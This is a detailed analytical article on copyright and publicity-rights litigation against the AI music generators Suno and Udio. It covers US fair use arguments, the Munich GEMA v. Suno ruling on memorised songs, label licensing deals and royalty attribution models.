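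Sony had already done the same to Udio. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again* reports that a New York court refused on 29 June to let Sony add more than 30,000 recordings to its first suit, and that Sony filed a second on 20 July. In the table, the minimum is the usual $750 per work, and the maximum is the $150,000 for wilful infringement.

| Suit | Recordings | Minimum | Maximum |
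|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony v. Suno, first suit | 560 | $420,000 | $84 million |
| Universal and Sony v. Suno, second suit | 60,202 | $45 million | $9.0 billion |
| Sony v. Udio, second suit | 30,117 | $23 million | $4.5 billion |

Suno was worth $5.4 billion when it raised money in June 2026, so the maximum in the second suit exceeds the company's value. The labels may never win close to that amount, but the possibility gives Suno a strong reason to settle. Suno says any infringement was innocent. If that defense succeeds, the award could fall to $200 a work, or about $12 million in the second suit.

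Other rights holders have also sued. Tony Justice, a country musician, brought proposed class actions against both companies in June 2025, and Saylor has let the YouTube claim in Justice's case against Suno proceed. *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026) reports that groups that own rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's tracks filed suits in November 2026. Unlike the labels, plaintiffs who own compositions can also sue over a Suno song that borrows a tune.

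A ruling on fair use in the first Suno case is unlikely before the second half of 2027, and Suno has asked Saylor to pause the second suit until then. As of March 2026, summary judgment motions were due on 8 January 2027, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Saylor changed the schedule again on 30 October. The first expert reports are now due on 28 January 2027 and the motions on 22 June.

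### Purpose, creativity and amount

Judges weigh the four fair use factors together. The first, the purpose and character of the use, depends largely on whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. The labels cite a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, which he based on a photograph. The Court held that when a commercial use has much the same purpose as the original, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the user has another justification. The labels say that people listen to Suno's songs for the same reasons they listen to records, and that Suno had no reason to use the recordings except to make competing music.

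Suno, by contrast, argues that it copied recordings to analyse them and build a tool people use to make new songs. Alsup accepted a similar argument about books, comparing Anthropic's models to an aspiring writer who learns from books in order to "create something different" (Fortune, 2026).

Music generators are harder to defend as fair use than chatbots. People use Claude to write code, summarise documents and answer questions, and few of those uses compete with a novel. Suno's product makes songs, which can compete with the labels' recordings. In Part 3 of its AI report, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office wrote that a company that trains a model on recordings to generate new ones aims to serve the same market and the same desire for entertainment. It considered this use modestly transformative at best. A model that removes distortion from old recordings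 would have a stronger claim to be transformative. The report does not bind judges, but it is the labels' best support on whether the use is transformative.

The second factor, the nature of the copied work, favours the labels because copyright protects creative works such as songs more strongly than factual ones, but courts rarely give it much weight. On the third factor, the amount used, the labels point out that Suno copied entire recordings. Suno can reply that Google won its case despite copying entire books, because a search index needs the full text. A judge would then ask whether Suno needed whole songs to train its model, which seems likely, and how much of those songs its users can extract. Google showed readers only short extracts. Suno says its safeguards prevent close copies, so evidence of memorisation would hurt it on this factor too.

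### Harm to the market

The fourth factor, harm to the market, raises the economic question of whether people listen to or license AI music in place of the recordings that Suno copied.

The labels focus on lost licensing income and competition from large numbers of new songs, since they do not claim that any Suno song is an infringing copy.

The record companies license recordings to streaming services, games, fitness companies and others. They say that Suno threatens this business because a customer who wants a song for an advertisement can generate a soundalike for almost nothing, and because an AI company that trains without permission does not pay for a training licence.

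The complaint about training licences is circular. If training is fair use, AI companies owe no fee, so the labels cannot prove that it is unfair merely by pointing to the fee they did not receive. Judge Eumi Lee recognised this difficulty in March 2025, in a case about song lyrics, when she said that the music publishers were asking her to define a market for AI training while fair use "remains unsettled" (Brittain, 2025). The Copyright Office was more sympathetic, concluding in Part 3 that where AI companies can already buy suitable licences, unlicensed training should count against them. The labels can now point to their own deals with Suno and Udio as proof of such a market, although Suno could answer that companies often pay for a licence to avoid a lawsuit.

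#### Market dilution in *Kadrey* and *Bartz*

The labels also warn that Suno's songs could "saturate the market" and drown out the recordings it was trained on, a kind of harm known as market dilution. Judge Vince Chhabria gave the fullest judicial account of this theory in *Kadrey v. Meta* on 25 June 2025. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books, arguing that Llama could reproduce passages and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. *Harmonizing AI and Copyright* (Fougere, 2025) recounts that Chhabria called these arguments "clear losers" and offered the plaintiffs a "potentially winning argument" instead. He reasoned that people can use a generative model to quickly produce so many competing works that the originals sell less well.

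Chhabria expected the effect to vary. AI romance novels might take many sales from ordinary ones written by people. A famous author's readers would probably keep buying her books, but an unknown writer might never get noticed.

The authors still lost because they had presented no meaningful evidence of dilution, while Meta had offered expert evidence that Llama had not reduced their sales. Chhabria also wrote, in a passage quoted by Barry Sookman (2025), that the authors "needed to win decisively on the fourth factor" because he considered Meta's use highly transformative. The amount of harm a plaintiff must prove therefore depends on the first factor. If Saylor finds Suno's use only modestly transformative, the labels could win with weaker evidence than the authors needed.

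Alsup had rejected the theory two days earlier in *Bartz*. He wrote that the authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. In his view, copyright encourages people to create and does not protect authors from that sort of competition. Chhabria disagreed with the comparison because teaching schoolchildren does not give a single person the means to produce countless books.

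In Part 3, the Copyright Office took the position that Chhabria would later take. It reasoned that the statute refers to any "effect" on the market, and that the speed and scale of AI output could reduce an author's sales and make her work harder to find. It noted that AI music can also dilute royalty pools, but acknowledged that the issue was new.

Alsup's objection is stronger than his comparison to schoolchildren suggests. Every new songwriter competes with older ones, and copyright has never let the older ones object to lawful competition. In *Sega*, the court allowed the copying even though Accolade's games competed with Sega's. Suno can argue that if competition from songs that copy nothing counts as harm, the labels gain some control over styles they do not own.

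But the fourth fair use factor concerns harm from the defendant's copying. A new songwriter usually copies nobody's recordings to get started, whereas Suno could not have built its model without them. The harm can also grow with the number of competing works. Sega faced a few rival games, while one subscriber could generate thousands of songs a year. These differences make Chhabria's reasoning more persuasive than Alsup's for music generators, but they do not show that any harm has occurred. Neither decision binds Saylor or Hellerstein, and the two judges could disagree with each other.

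### Song lyrics in *Concord v. Anthropic*

The first fair use ruling about music may come from Judge Lee's case, although it concerns a chatbot. Universal's publishing company, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 for training Claude on their lyrics. In March 2025 Lee refused to stop the training while the case proceeded because the publishers had not shown that it was causing them irreparable harm. In October 2025 she let them pursue claims that Anthropic is responsible when Claude's users generate copyrighted lyrics, as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* reports.

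Both sides have now asked for a decision without a trial. The publishers' motion concerns 499 songs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). It also said that it had no particular need for these lyrics. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports the publishers' response that if Anthropic did not need the lyrics, it had no justification for copying them.

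Suno is in the opposite position. It cannot plausibly deny needing music, and that need gives it a better explanation for the copying, but it needed music because it sells a product that makes more of it.

Lee's comments have been mixed. At a hearing on 21 October 2026 she seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics, which combine existing songs, might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). She had not ruled by early November. That month a federal judge in California dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them amend their complaint. Those claims also named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat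 Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

A win for Anthropic would help Suno argue that training can be transformative. It would help less on dilution, because most people do not use Claude to write songs. A ruling that distinguishes exact lyrics from mash-ups could matter more, since Saylor may have to distinguish Suno's near-copies from its ordinary songs.

### What evidence would prove dilution

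In the second suit, the labels cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026. Plays and payments would be better evidence, since most uploads could go unheard. The labels would also have to separate Suno's songs from those of Udio and other generators, which they could do by fingerprinting Suno's output, as they did with its training data.

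They would then need to estimate what people would have played if Suno's songs had not existed. One method is to compare genres. Suppose AI tracks become common in quiet piano music but remain rare in rock. If human-made piano music loses 12% of its plays while human-made rock loses 2%, the gap of ten percentage points is evidence of substitution, provided nothing else changed for piano music, such as the playlists that feature it. An experiment would be more convincing. A streaming service could stop recommending AI tracks to a random group of listeners and see whether they play more human-made music or listen less.

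Suno's cap on downloads may have created a rough natural experiment. If it sharply reduced the number of new AI releases after September 2026, the labels' experts could check whether human-made music in the most affected genres recovered. But they have only until January to write their first reports, and songs released before the cap are still available.

The labels must also connect the harm to their own recordings. Their complaint features "Johnny B. Goode" and "Great Balls of Fire", and few people who want to hear those songs will settle for an AI imitation. Famous recordings may be the worst examples for proving dilution, just as Chhabria expected famous authors to suffer least. Anonymous background music is much easier to replace, but the lawsuit may not include recordings by the musicians who make it. Royalty dilution avoids this problem because it lowers the payment for plays of Chuck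 Berry too. But the labels would have to persuade a judge that a smaller share of the royalty pool harms the value of a recording that has lost no listeners.

Licensing records could provide more direct proof. If an advertising agency asked for the price of a 1950s rock recording and then used a Suno track instead, the labels could name the lost customer and the fee. A few dozen such cases would show that substitution happens, but not how much the labels have lost overall.

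Suno's best reply may be that the same harm would have happened anyway. A company could train a generator entirely on licensed or public-domain music and still flood the streaming services. If its songs drew as many listeners as Suno's, the harm would come from AI music in general, not from the unlicensed copying. To answer this, the labels would have to show that their recordings made Suno's songs more appealing. They could ask listeners to compare Suno's output with that of a model trained without major-label music, or compare how many plays each receives.

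The labels do not have to wait until the damage is severe. The statute refers to the *potential* market, and courts ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, so the labels can rely on a well-supported forecast as well as on past losses. They also do not have to prove the full amount of harm in 2027. To avoid losing on summary judgment, as the plaintiffs did in *Kadrey*, they need enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in their favour. Suno, which has the burden of proving fair use, has already told the court that the labels have suffered "no provable injury".

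## The German ruling in GEMA v. Suno

While Suno waits for an American ruling on fair use, it has already lost a case in Germany. On 31 July, Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that Suno had infringed copyright by training on six well-known songs, storing them in its models and returning close versions of them to users.

GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued Suno in January 2025. Its claim covered only melodies and harmonies, not lyrics or recordings. Because it was suing over compositions, GEMA could argue that Suno's songs themselves infringed copyright, whereas the American labels use the songs only as evidence of training.

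### How GEMA got the songs back

GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics and title into Suno with a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They gave no melody, chords or rhythm. They repeated the same prompt up to 176 times, using versions 3.5 and 4 of the generator, and submitted one result for each song. At a hearing in March 2026, the judges listened to all the originals and outputs. They also compared the scores.

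| Song | Identical prompts | What the judges found in the output |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | Same key, tempo and four sections; chorus melody almost identical |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | Verse melody almost identical; simpler synthesiser riffs |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | Same question and answer between voices, with a few changed notes; different string lines |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | One small difference in the verse melody; faster beat, no closing trumpet solo |
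| "Rasputin" | 8 | Same rhythm; chorus melody runs below the original like a second voice |
| "Mambo No. 5" (Lou Bega's refrain) | 4 | Same repeated phrase over a similar alternating bass; some notes a semitone flat |

"Rasputin" is the loosest match. Part of its verse closely resembles a Turkish folk song, "Kâtibim", so the court based the song's copyright protection on how the composers had joined a folk-like verse to a new chorus. It heard the same combination in Suno's version. Suno argued that none of the six songs was original enough for copyright, but its own expert had found original elements in at least five of them.

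Suno also argued that the lyrics had steered the generator towards the tunes, because syllables and stresses shape a melody. The judges replied that the same words can fit a slow ballad or a fast dance song, and that lyrics do not determine pitch or harmony. Repeating a prompt also does not push the model towards a particular tune, since every attempt starts from the same probabilities.

Repeated prompting does give the tester more results to choose from. Suno returns two songs for each prompt, so GEMA had up to 352 versions of "Atemlos" to pick from. But even if the lyrics and genre left only two equally likely choices for each of 30 notes, there would be about a billion possible melodies, and the chance of producing a particular one in 352 attempts would be about one in three million. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, and Suno did not argue for it.

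The judgment establishes that Suno could return these six songs, but not how often it did. GEMA said it had received other infringing versions of them but did not submit those versions. Cover versions weaken the American labels' evidence but do not help Suno here, because a cover contains the same composition as the original and Suno did not dispute that it had trained on all six works.

### Do the model's weights contain a copy?

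The court held that the trained models were unlawful copies. Under German law, a reproduction is any physical fixation that lets people perceive a work, directly or with technical help. EU law similarly covers copies made "in any manner and in any form". Simple prompts returned the songs, and chance could not explain this, so the judges concluded that the models' parameters (weights) held enough of each song to recreate it. Some of the servers that stored the models were in Germany, so German law applied to those copies.

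The same chamber had taken this step for lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports that on 11 November 2025 the court granted most of GEMA's claims over the lyrics of German songs. It rejected a claim that OpenAI had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that the court found the lyrics of the nine songs memorised in the models behind ChatGPT. The court also held that simple prompts did not make the user responsible for the copying.

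Lyrics are easier to check for copying than music because a reader can compare them word by word. In the Suno case, however, matching lyrics were not evidence of copying, because GEMA had typed them into Suno itself. The judges had to decide whether an average listener would recognise the original music despite the changes.

Suno denied that its models contained any songs. It said the weights record general patterns and are too small to hold even 1% of the training data. It also said that converting a recording into tokens discards detail, so nobody could rebuild the exact recording from them. Suno further argued that a copy must have a stable, identifiable form, and that no "parameter player" exists to play a song from a model's weights.

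The court answered that GEMA had to prove only that the model stored six songs, not the whole training set. It reasoned that an MP3 file also discards detail but is still a copy, and that no single parameter has to contain a tune, because some image files also scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. It added that anyone with a computer could play the songs by using Suno.

The comparison with an MP3 is imperfect, because an MP3 file gives the same song every time and GEMA needed repeated attempts. The judges explained that the neural network always calculates the same probabilities from the same input, but the system then picks among the likely tokens partly at random. This is a good answer to the claim that the model has no stable content, though it would be more convincing if someone had switched off the random choice and checked whether the original tune came out. The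 court refused Suno's request for an expert on whether the songs were stored, partly because it considered the meaning of "reproduction" a legal question.

Suno's own account of its technology also weakens its case. Suno told the court that when the training data contain several versions of a song, the model learns stronger links between the song's title or lyrics and its key, rhythm and other features. A user who enters unusual lyrics from the training data will then tend to get music similar to that song. Suno calls this a statistical relationship and the court calls it memorisation, but the distinction matters little to the composer if the model can reproduce a whole chorus.

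The finding limits how far filters can protect an AI company. Suno said it now had filters that stop users from entering copyrighted lyrics word for word. Filters may prevent infringing outputs, but they do not remove the copy in the model. They may also miss some of these outputs, and the court cited the research on sound-alike lyrics.

### Delivering the songs to users

The court dismissed GEMA's claim that Suno infringed the right of making works available to the public. That right covers works that people can access whenever they choose, as on a streaming service, and a user who may need 176 attempts to get a work cannot access it that way. Some summaries of the case wrongly report that GEMA won this claim, including CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), an entry in a law firm's case tracker.

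The judges relied instead on the broader right of communication to the public. Suno's application had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024, so a substantial number of people could get the songs even if only one prompt in 176 succeeded. Either right would make Suno liable, but GEMA submitted only one output per song and might have won the dismissed claim with evidence that Suno reproduced the songs reliably.

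Suno argued that GEMA had made the infringing songs itself, by entering lyrics in breach of the terms of service. The court held Suno responsible because Suno had chosen the training data and had designed and trained the model, while the prompts specified almost nothing about the music. The result might be different if a user kept rewording her prompts to push the generator towards a particular tune.

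The US Copyright Office used much the same reasoning to conclude that repeatedly retrying a prompt does not make a user the author of the result. An AI company that argues in one court that its users create the songs will have difficulty arguing in another that those users control too little to own them.

### The text and data mining exception

Suno's main fallback defence under German law was the exception for text and data mining, which comes from a 2019 EU directive. The exception lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically for information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Copyright owners receive no payment, but they can opt out by reserving their rights.

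The court accepted that AI developers can use the text and data mining exception. It covers the copies they make when they collect recordings and convert them for training, because the analysis extracts only information, which nobody owns. It does not cover a song that the model has memorised, because the model then contains the composer's expression, and that copy is not needed for any further analysis. Suno argued that the exception covers every copy that arises during the process, but the directive permits only copies made for the purpose of mining.

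Suno also lacked lawful access. It admitted taking all six songs from YouTube, and the court found that it had bypassed the site's rolling cipher to do so. The judges held that being able to listen to the songs for free on YouTube did not entitle Suno to download them. A developer who rips music for training inside the EU could lose the exception for lack of lawful access, even if its model memorises nothing.

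GEMA had also argued that the exception did not apply because GEMA and YouTube had both reserved their rights. Suno replied that a notice on GEMA's website was not in the machine-readable form the law requires. The court did not need to settle this, so other composers still do not know whether such a notice protects them.

The judges wrote that the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works if developers cannot prevent memorisation with the methods now available. Read strictly, this could require licences for most large models trained in the EU. But the court also stated that not all models memorise their training data, and it identified repeated copies of a work as a likely cause of memorisation. A developer who removed duplicates and tested for memorisation would have a better defence than Suno had.

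### Training in the United States

The court also rejected fair use, as Copyhype and other early reports said, but the published judgment gives a narrower reason than those reports suggested. The judges accepted that training a music generator can be transformative in general. They decided all four fair use factors against Suno because its models had returned recognisable versions of these six songs, and those versions serve the same purpose as the originals. They distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because neither case involved outputs that reproduced substantial parts of the authors' books.

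The court found that close copies could directly replace the originals, and did not rely on market dilution. It mentioned a post in which a Suno investor said she had moved most of her listening to the service. One investor's habits are weak evidence about listeners in general, but Suno had the burden of proof and offered no evidence of how its customers listen.

American judges do not have to follow this reading of their law. They may also consider Suno's use as a whole, and most of the recordings it copied may never appear recognisably in its output.

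German courts rarely rule on copying in America. German law allows a collecting society to bring all its claims against one infringer before a single court. Lawmakers explained the rule in 1962 with the example of a travelling organiser who infringed copyright in one town after another. The Munich judges applied it to infringements in another country. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that other rights holders cannot use this route. Applying the rule to foreign infringements may be the part of the judgment most vulnerable on appeal, and a higher court could reject it without overturning the findings about copying in Germany.

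### The orders and the appeal

The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training in the United States, storing them in models in Germany and delivering them to German users. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. Suno must also disclose its use of four of the songs and the income from them, and pay damages, in an amount the court has not yet set. The damages do not cover the two Alphaville songs, "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", because one of their three composers had not signed an agreement with GEMA for this case.

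GEMA can enforce the ban before the judgment becomes final if it deposits security of €150,000 for each part. The immediate effect on Suno may still be modest, since the order concerns six songs and two older versions of the generator. The larger risk is that GEMA could bring the same claim for other songs in its repertoire.

Suno told Reuters that it was considering an appeal, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026). In a statement quoted by Green (2026) in *Humans 1, AI 0*, the company said the ruling rested on "a fundamental mischaracterization" of its technology, its users' behaviour and US law.

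Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the earlier OpenAI judgment was also under appeal in August 2026. Both appeals could depend on what counts as a reproduction under EU law, which only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle for all member states. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges in the OpenAI case cited a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25, that could clarify the point. In July they refused Suno's request to refer questions to the Court of Justice because they considered the existing case law clear enough. Their judgment acknowledges that German legal scholars disagree, which suggests that the law is less clear than the judges thought.

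Koda, GEMA's Danish counterpart, has also sued Suno. A Danish court would not have to follow the Munich ruling, but it may find the reasoning persuasive because it would apply the same EU rules on reproduction and data mining. Koda cannot use the German rule that let GEMA add its American claims.

### Songs that resemble nothing in particular

GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents the judgment as confirmation that AI companies need a licence to use GEMA's repertoire. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes it more cautiously, as a ruling about models that reproduce protected works in response to fairly simple prompts. The cautious reading is closer to the judgment's text, because every finding of infringement depends on music that the judges could recognise. They did not consider an ordinary Suno song that borrows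 only a genre, a mood or a kind of drum beat.

A composer would therefore have a harder case if Suno trained on her song but never reproduced it in an output. Without an infringing output, she would struggle to prove that the model contained her work. Famous songs are easier to protect because the training data probably include many versions of them, which makes memorisation more likely. A rule against recognisable copies may do little for musicians who write quiet background music, because listeners can switch to an AI piano piece that does not resemble any particular human one.

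## The licensing deals and the musicians' lawsuit over names and styles

By the time GEMA won in Munich, Universal and Warner had settled some of their own lawsuits and sold licences. A licence lets a company train a music generator without relying on fair use. It is still unclear how much of the money reaches musicians, and whether a record company can give permission for everything that makes a performer recognisable.

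### What Universal and Warner agreed

At the end of October 2025, Universal Music Group (2025) announced a "compensatory legal settlement" with Udio and licences for its recordings and compositions. Udio would train a new system on authorised music and open it in 2026 as a subscription service where people customise, stream and share songs. Until then, its existing product would continue as a "walled garden", with users' songs kept inside Udio.

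Warner settled with Udio on 19 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio (Correct)* (2025), and with Suno six days later. Warner Music Group (2025) said that under the Suno agreement, Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and withdraw its existing ones. Free users would no longer be able to download songs, while paying users would get a monthly download allowance and could buy more. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner.

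Udio's walled garden protects musicians' streaming royalties more than Suno's download cap does. A song that cannot leave Udio never reaches Spotify, so it cannot dilute anyone's share of Spotify's royalty pool. Udio may still take up time that people would have spent on human-made music, but the pool doesn't shrink when subscribers listen less, so this lowers musicians' total streaming income only if people cancel their Spotify subscriptions. Suno's songs can still reach Spotify and draw from the pool, though the cap allows fewer per subscriber than before.

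Warner promised artists and songwriters "full control" over whether AI songs use their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions. That list does not include recordings, so a singer could apparently refuse to let Suno's users make songs in her voice while Warner still licenses her albums for training. Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026) notes that the industry is still debating whether a label needs each artist's consent to include the recordings it controls in an AI deal.

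Universal did not say how much money was involved, and neither Warner nor Suno disclosed financial terms, according to Hollywood Entertainment News' *AI-Music Heavyweight Suno Partners With Warner Music Group After Lawsuit Settlement*. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a licence makes up for the income a musician might lose to AI music.

### Suno's licensed model

Suno released three models in September 2026: the standard v6, the less predictable v6-wild and the free v6-mini. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said in Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) that the company had built v6 from the ground up and trained it on licensed Warner music and Suno user data. He said it had also used technical lessons and information about users' preferences from its earlier models, which it will retire. Suno is now adding music from BMG and from participating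 artists at Believe, a distributor that blocked Suno songs as recently as April.

The user data make it hard to tell how fully licensed v6 is. If the data include songs that people made with the older models, v6 was trained indirectly on unlicensed recordings, which is similar to what the labels still suing Suno allege. If the data are only ratings and prompts, that objection is much weaker.

Brody said the agreements share revenue with rights holders but would not give the terms. Products that artists can opt into and be paid for are "phase two". The singer Ali Gatie is already testing one that lets fans change the lyrics and production of his songs. By September, Suno had delivered the licensed models and download limits, but the new source of income for performers was still mostly a plan.

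### How to divide the licence money

Suno passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue in February 2026. If it paid a fifth of that, $60 million a year, to rights holders, and they divided it equally among 10 million recordings, each recording would earn $6 a year. That is about what 2,100 plays earn on Spotify at Wu and colleagues' rate.

Dividing by catalogue size is cheap and simple, but it rewards volume. Dividing by streaming share uses figures the industry already has, but it pays most to the most popular recordings, even if the model learned little from them. It also lets fraudsters who inflate plays collect licence money too. A third method pays each catalogue according to its estimated influence on the songs the generator makes. The table divides $100,000 among three invented catalogues, with assumed influence shares of 30%, 50% and 20%.

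| Catalogue | Tracks | Plays | By size | By streaming share | By influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background-music producer | 900 | 9 million | $90,000 | $9,000 | $30,000 |
| Pop singer | 60 | 90 million | $6,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| Folk-punk band | 40 | 1 million | $4,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |

Influence seems the fairest basis, because it pays people for what the company used. But it is hard to measure, because training mixes the effects of every recording into the same parameters. The direct test is to retrain the model without one catalogue and see how much worse it becomes at producing a given output, but a company with thousands of catalogues would have to retrain thousands of times.

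Even this test can be misleading. If two pianists sound alike, removing either one's music changes little, because the model can learn the style from the other. Each then gets almost no credit, although removing both might leave the model unable to produce that kind of music.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, worked out how a company should pay when it can measure influence only roughly. In their model, each rights holder gets a fixed fee plus a royalty on the revenue that the measurement credits to her catalogue. A higher royalty rate ties her pay more closely to her contribution. It also exposes her to errors in the measurement, so her income jumps around for no good reason. The benefit grows in proportion to the rate and the cost in proportion to its square, which gives a best rate of

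royalty rate = I / α, where I = SNR / (1 + SNR).

Here α is her risk aversion, which is higher the more she prefers steady payments. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of her true contribution divided by the variance of the measurement error. I is the informativeness of the measurement, from 0 for a useless one to 1 for a perfect one.

In this example, α = 2 and the measurement attributes $10,000 more revenue than usual to a catalogue in one month. The model uses each score's difference from the average, so the royalty can raise the musician's pay above the fixed fee or lower it below.

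| Quality of measurement | SNR | I | Royalty rate | Extra pay that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of current methods | 0.05 | 0.048 | 2.4% | $238 |
| Error varies as much as the contribution | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | $2,500 |
| Perfect | unlimited | 1 | 50% | $5,000 |

The 0.05 comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained an open audio model, Stable Audio Open, further on 22 artists' catalogues. They then trained 22 more versions, each without one of the artists, and used the differences on 200 generated clips as the true influence. They tested two faster methods, which estimate influence without retraining, against this measure. The methods ranked artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly a thousand. Under one method, the scores of six of the 22 artists fell when their true influence rose. At most one catalogue, 31 tracks of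 classical music, had an influence that could be measured well enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee, and only for an artist with little aversion to risk. A second experiment, on the melodies and harmonies of 100 artists, found no such catalogue.

The experiment is much smaller in scale than a commercial generator. A single catalogue probably has less influence on a model trained on millions of recordings, so its influence would be harder to detect. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust any company that now claims to pay musicians according to how much their work influences a model.

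The model by Zhang and colleagues is a weaker argument for flat fees than it first appears, because its assumptions favour them. Royalties are risky, so a risk-averse musician wants extra pay to accept them, and the company gains nothing in return. A company that cared only about profit would therefore pay a fixed fee even if it could measure influence perfectly. Royalties enter the model only because Zhang and colleagues add the separate goal of matching pay to contribution. A share of revenue divided among musicians according to their streams also grows with the company's income and requires no measure of influence, though it pays little to the folk-punk band.

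In the model, the company sets the fixed fee just high enough to match what the musician would earn by refusing. If AI songs take her listeners, she earns less on her own and will accept a smaller fee, so displacement can reduce the payment that is supposed to compensate for it. Musicians with distinctive styles are better placed, because a company that offers everyone the same terms will lose them first and cannot rebuild their sound from other people's recordings.

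### "Heart on My Sleeve" and rights in a voice

In April 2023 an anonymous songwriter called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song with AI imitations of Drake's and The Weeknd's voices. It drew hundreds of thousands of plays on Spotify before the streaming services removed it at Universal's request. Randy Travis's team later used a similar method for his own record, but Drake and The Weeknd had not agreed to the imitation of their voices.

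Universal could not easily use copyright against the track. Ghostwriter had written the tune and words himself, and US law lets people imitate the sound of a recording. The track's removal from YouTube reportedly depended on the producer's tag at the start, which was a short sample from an existing recording. Without the tag, the track would have been harder to remove on copyright grounds, even with the same two voices.

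Copyright does not protect a style either, because it covers only particular songs, and a style is a way of making many. The boundary between a song and its style is hard to draw. In 2018 an appeals court upheld a verdict that "Blurred Lines" had infringed a Marvin Gaye song, and the dissenting judge objected that the majority was letting Gaye's family own a style. In 2024 another appeals court ruled for Ed Sheeran, holding that a common chord progression and rhythm were building blocks anyone could use.

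The reason for leaving styles free is that musicians learn by borrowing them. One example is Jason Isbell, an American singer-songwriter who is suing Suno. Isbell, Lowery, Forsyth and Calle's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes how the session players of Muscle Shoals, Alabama, "mentored and shaped" Isbell as a young man. If those players had owned their sound, he might have needed their permission to make his first album.

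Names and voices fall under another kind of law, the right of publicity, which generally lets people control the commercial use of their identity. The right belongs to the performer, even if someone else owns the recordings. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford, whose advertising agency had hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her after she turned down a commercial. The court held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could be unlawful in California. It also reasoned that federal copyright law did not block her claim, because copyright does not cover a voice. Tom Waits later won more than $2 million over an imitation of his voice in a snack advertisement.

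These cases are limited because both concerned advertisements and widely recognised voices. In 2006 the same appeals court rejected a claim by the singer Debra Laws, whose record company had licensed a sample of her voice for a Jennifer Lopez song. The court held that copyright law governed the use of an actual recording, so she could not use state law to control it. Suno could cite that decision to argue that a label's licence is enough for training. The decision would help Suno less with a new song that imitates the singer's voice.

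Since "Heart on My Sleeve", some states have changed their laws to address AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice against simulation and can make a company liable for a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. Suno can argue that its tool has a different primary purpose. The NO FAKES Act, introduced in Congress in 2024 and again in April 2025, would give everyone a national right to control highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance. Because a replica must be readily identifiable as a particular person, the bill would cover Ghostwriter's imitation of Drake but probably not a song that merely reminds listeners of Isbell.

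The musicians suing Suno in 2026 relied on state law, which varies. Their complaint invokes the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico.

### What Isbell and the other musicians say Suno took

Isbell filed the proposed class action in Boston on 31 August 2026 with three other musicians: David Lowery, a singer in the rock bands Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven; the blues musician Guy Forsyth; and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle. In the complaint, which makes no copyright claim, they accuse Suno of building a model in which a musician's name works as a "retrieval key". When someone types the name, they say, Suno returns a song, a description and a picture that evoke the musician.

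Typing "jason isbell" into version 5 produced "Paper Bell", an Americana song with fingerpicked acoustic guitar and, according to the plaintiffs, his clear voice and country twang. The prompt "Camper Van Beethoven" produced quirky late-1980s alternative rock with touches of accordion and fiddle. For "buddy guy", a paid version of the generator produced a slow Chicago blues whose singer, the plaintiffs say, resembles Guy in tone and phrasing. The plaintiffs argue that because each prompt contained only a name, everything else in the songs must have come from Suno.

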